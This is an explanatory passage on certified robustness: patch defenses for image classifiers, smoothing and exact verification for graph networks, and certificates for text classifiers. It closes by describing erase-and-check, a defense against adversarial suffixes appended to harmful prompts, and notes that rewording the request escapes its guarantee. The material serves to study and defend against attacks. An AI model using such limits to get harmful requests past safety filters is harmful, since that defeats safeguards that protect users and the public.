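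Even this certificate guarantees only that the label matches the one MRCert would give the clean image, provided the input contains at most one patch of the stated size. If the classifier misclassifies the clean sign, MRCert can certify the wrong label.

### Larger patches and more of them

A certificate against a 2% patch gives no guarantee against a 3% patch. The developer can design the defense for larger patches, but then each mask hides more of the object, or each patch touches more columns. The certified accuracy of the smoothed ViT-B falls from 43.8% for patches covering 1% of the image to 34.3% for 3%. Cools and colleagues tested wearable patterns that covered 30–60%, far outside this range.

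Defending against several patches is even harder, because PatchCleanser needs two masks to cover two patches and four to check the result. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor the smoothing method they tested could certify any 224×224 image against two patches of 48×48 pixels, each less than 5% of the area. A square mask may also fail to cover a long, thin sticker. The guarantee also excludes faint noise over the whole image, because no mask can cover it.

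### Randomised smoothing on graphs

An attacker can scatter changes across a graph, so covering one region doesn't help. Randomised smoothing instead classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and returns the most common label. If the attacker changes only a few edges, the random copies of the attacked graph look much like those of the clean one, which limits how much the vote can change.

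The noise has to suit a sparse graph. Cora-ML has 7,981 edges and about 3.9 million pairs of nodes, so flipping each pair with a probability of 1% would add about 39,000 false edges. In 2020, Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann proposed separate probabilities for deleting and adding edges, so that the probability of adding one can be much smaller.

Suppose the noise deletes each edge with 60% probability and adds each missing edge with 0.01% probability, and the right class wins 95% of the votes. If the attacker adds an edge, the noise removes it in 60% of the copies, which then look like noisy copies of the clean graph. Even if the right class lost all the other votes, it would keep about 0.95 × 0.6 = 57% and still win. With two added edges, the guaranteed share falls to 0.95 × 0.6² = 34%, so there is no certificate.

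Deletions are easier to certify. The noise already deletes any four particular edges in 0.6⁴ = 13% of the clean copies. At worst, all the opposing votes, 5% of the total, come from that 13%. Deleting the four edges would then raise the opposing share to about 39%, still below a majority. With five deletions it could reach 64%. The same model therefore has a certificate against four deleted edges but only one added edge, a difference that a single figure for "edges changed" wouldn't show.

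Testers have to estimate the 95% by sampling, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. It covers the vote over noisy graphs, not a single run of the original classifier on the input without added noise.

### Exact verification of graph networks

Exact verification avoids sampling and applies to the original classifier. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, translate the model and the attack into a set of equations and inequalities. Each edge that the attacker may change gets a variable $pe_{u,v}$, which is 1 if the attacker changes it and 0 otherwise. For a budget of Δ edges and a target t with predicted class ĉ, their tool, GNNev, asks a solver whether

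$$\sum_{(u,v)} pe_{u,v} \leq \Delta \quad \text{and} \quad \max_{c \neq \hat c}\, y_{t,c} \geq y_{t,\hat c}$$

can both hold, where y is the model's score for each class. If they can't, no attack within the budget changes the prediction. If they can, the solver's solution is a working attack. Certificates from masks and smoothing often leave a case undecided, but exact verification gives a definite answer whenever the solver finishes.

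GNNev's solver starts with only the model's last layer and rough limits on what the earlier layers could produce. If no attack is possible even within these limits, the proof is complete. Otherwise, GNNev adds the preceding layer and tries again. It needs only the nodes whose information can reach the target, so the size of that neighbourhood matters more than the size of the whole graph.

The models had three layers, and each case had a limit of 300 seconds. On Cora, a network of about 2,700 papers, GNNev solved every case within 40 seconds when the attacker could delete up to two edges and the model summed over neighbours. On CiteSeer, it needed up to 120 seconds. Models that take the maximum over neighbours became noticeably slower to verify at budgets of five or more. GNNev can also handle added edges, but the experiments allowed them only between sampled pairs of nodes, because the computation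 grows quickly with the number of edges the attacker may change. The global attacks in earlier tests changed hundreds of edges, far more than these budgets allow.

Exact verification can also measure a weakness precisely. Liu and colleagues tested one fraud-detection model on Amazon data by letting the attacker change only the length of a username, to between one and ten characters. This flipped the prediction for 29.1% of nodes. No attack within that range could flip a node that the solver had proved safe.

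If the perturbation set contains graphs in which the node's true class has changed, a proof that the prediction never changes shows that the model is over-robust, because it keeps the same prediction on those graphs too.

### Synonyms and free-form prompts

Certificates for text usually cover a fixed list of substitutes for each word. In 2019, Jia and colleagues trained text classifiers with interval bounds. This method replaces each word's vector with a range that includes the vectors of all its substitutes, then calculates the range of possible outputs layer by layer.

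For example, suppose a classifier adds up one score per word, and a review has three important words whose scores can fall as low as 1.2, −0.2 and −0.9 when an attacker swaps in substitutes. The total can't fall below 0.1, so the review is still classified as positive. If each word has 50 substitutes, this one sum covers 51³, or 132,651, versions of the review. In a deep network, the ranges widen at every layer and soon include outputs that no real text could produce, so the model needs special training to keep them narrow.

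Smoothing works for text as well. SAFER, which Ye, Gong and Liu introduced in 2020, classifies many copies of a text, each with words randomly replaced by synonyms, and returns the most common label. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it can protect a model whose weights are secret. Both kinds of certificate depend on the list of substitutes. Neither covers an attacker who uses a synonym that isn't on the list, misspells a word or rewrites the sentence. If the list includes a word that reverses the meaning, the model can be certified only if its prediction stays the same after that substitution.

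Free-form prompts don't fit this framework, because there is no original prompt that the attack has to stay close to and no single right answer to preserve.

A certificate is possible for a narrower attack, in which the attacker appends a short suffix to a harmful request. In 2023, Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, which deletes the last token of a prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and runs a safety filter on every version. One of these versions is the original request, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, no suffix within the limit can get it past the defence. As with the masks, the proof depends on removing everything the attacker added, so it doesn't hold if the attacker rewords the request instead.
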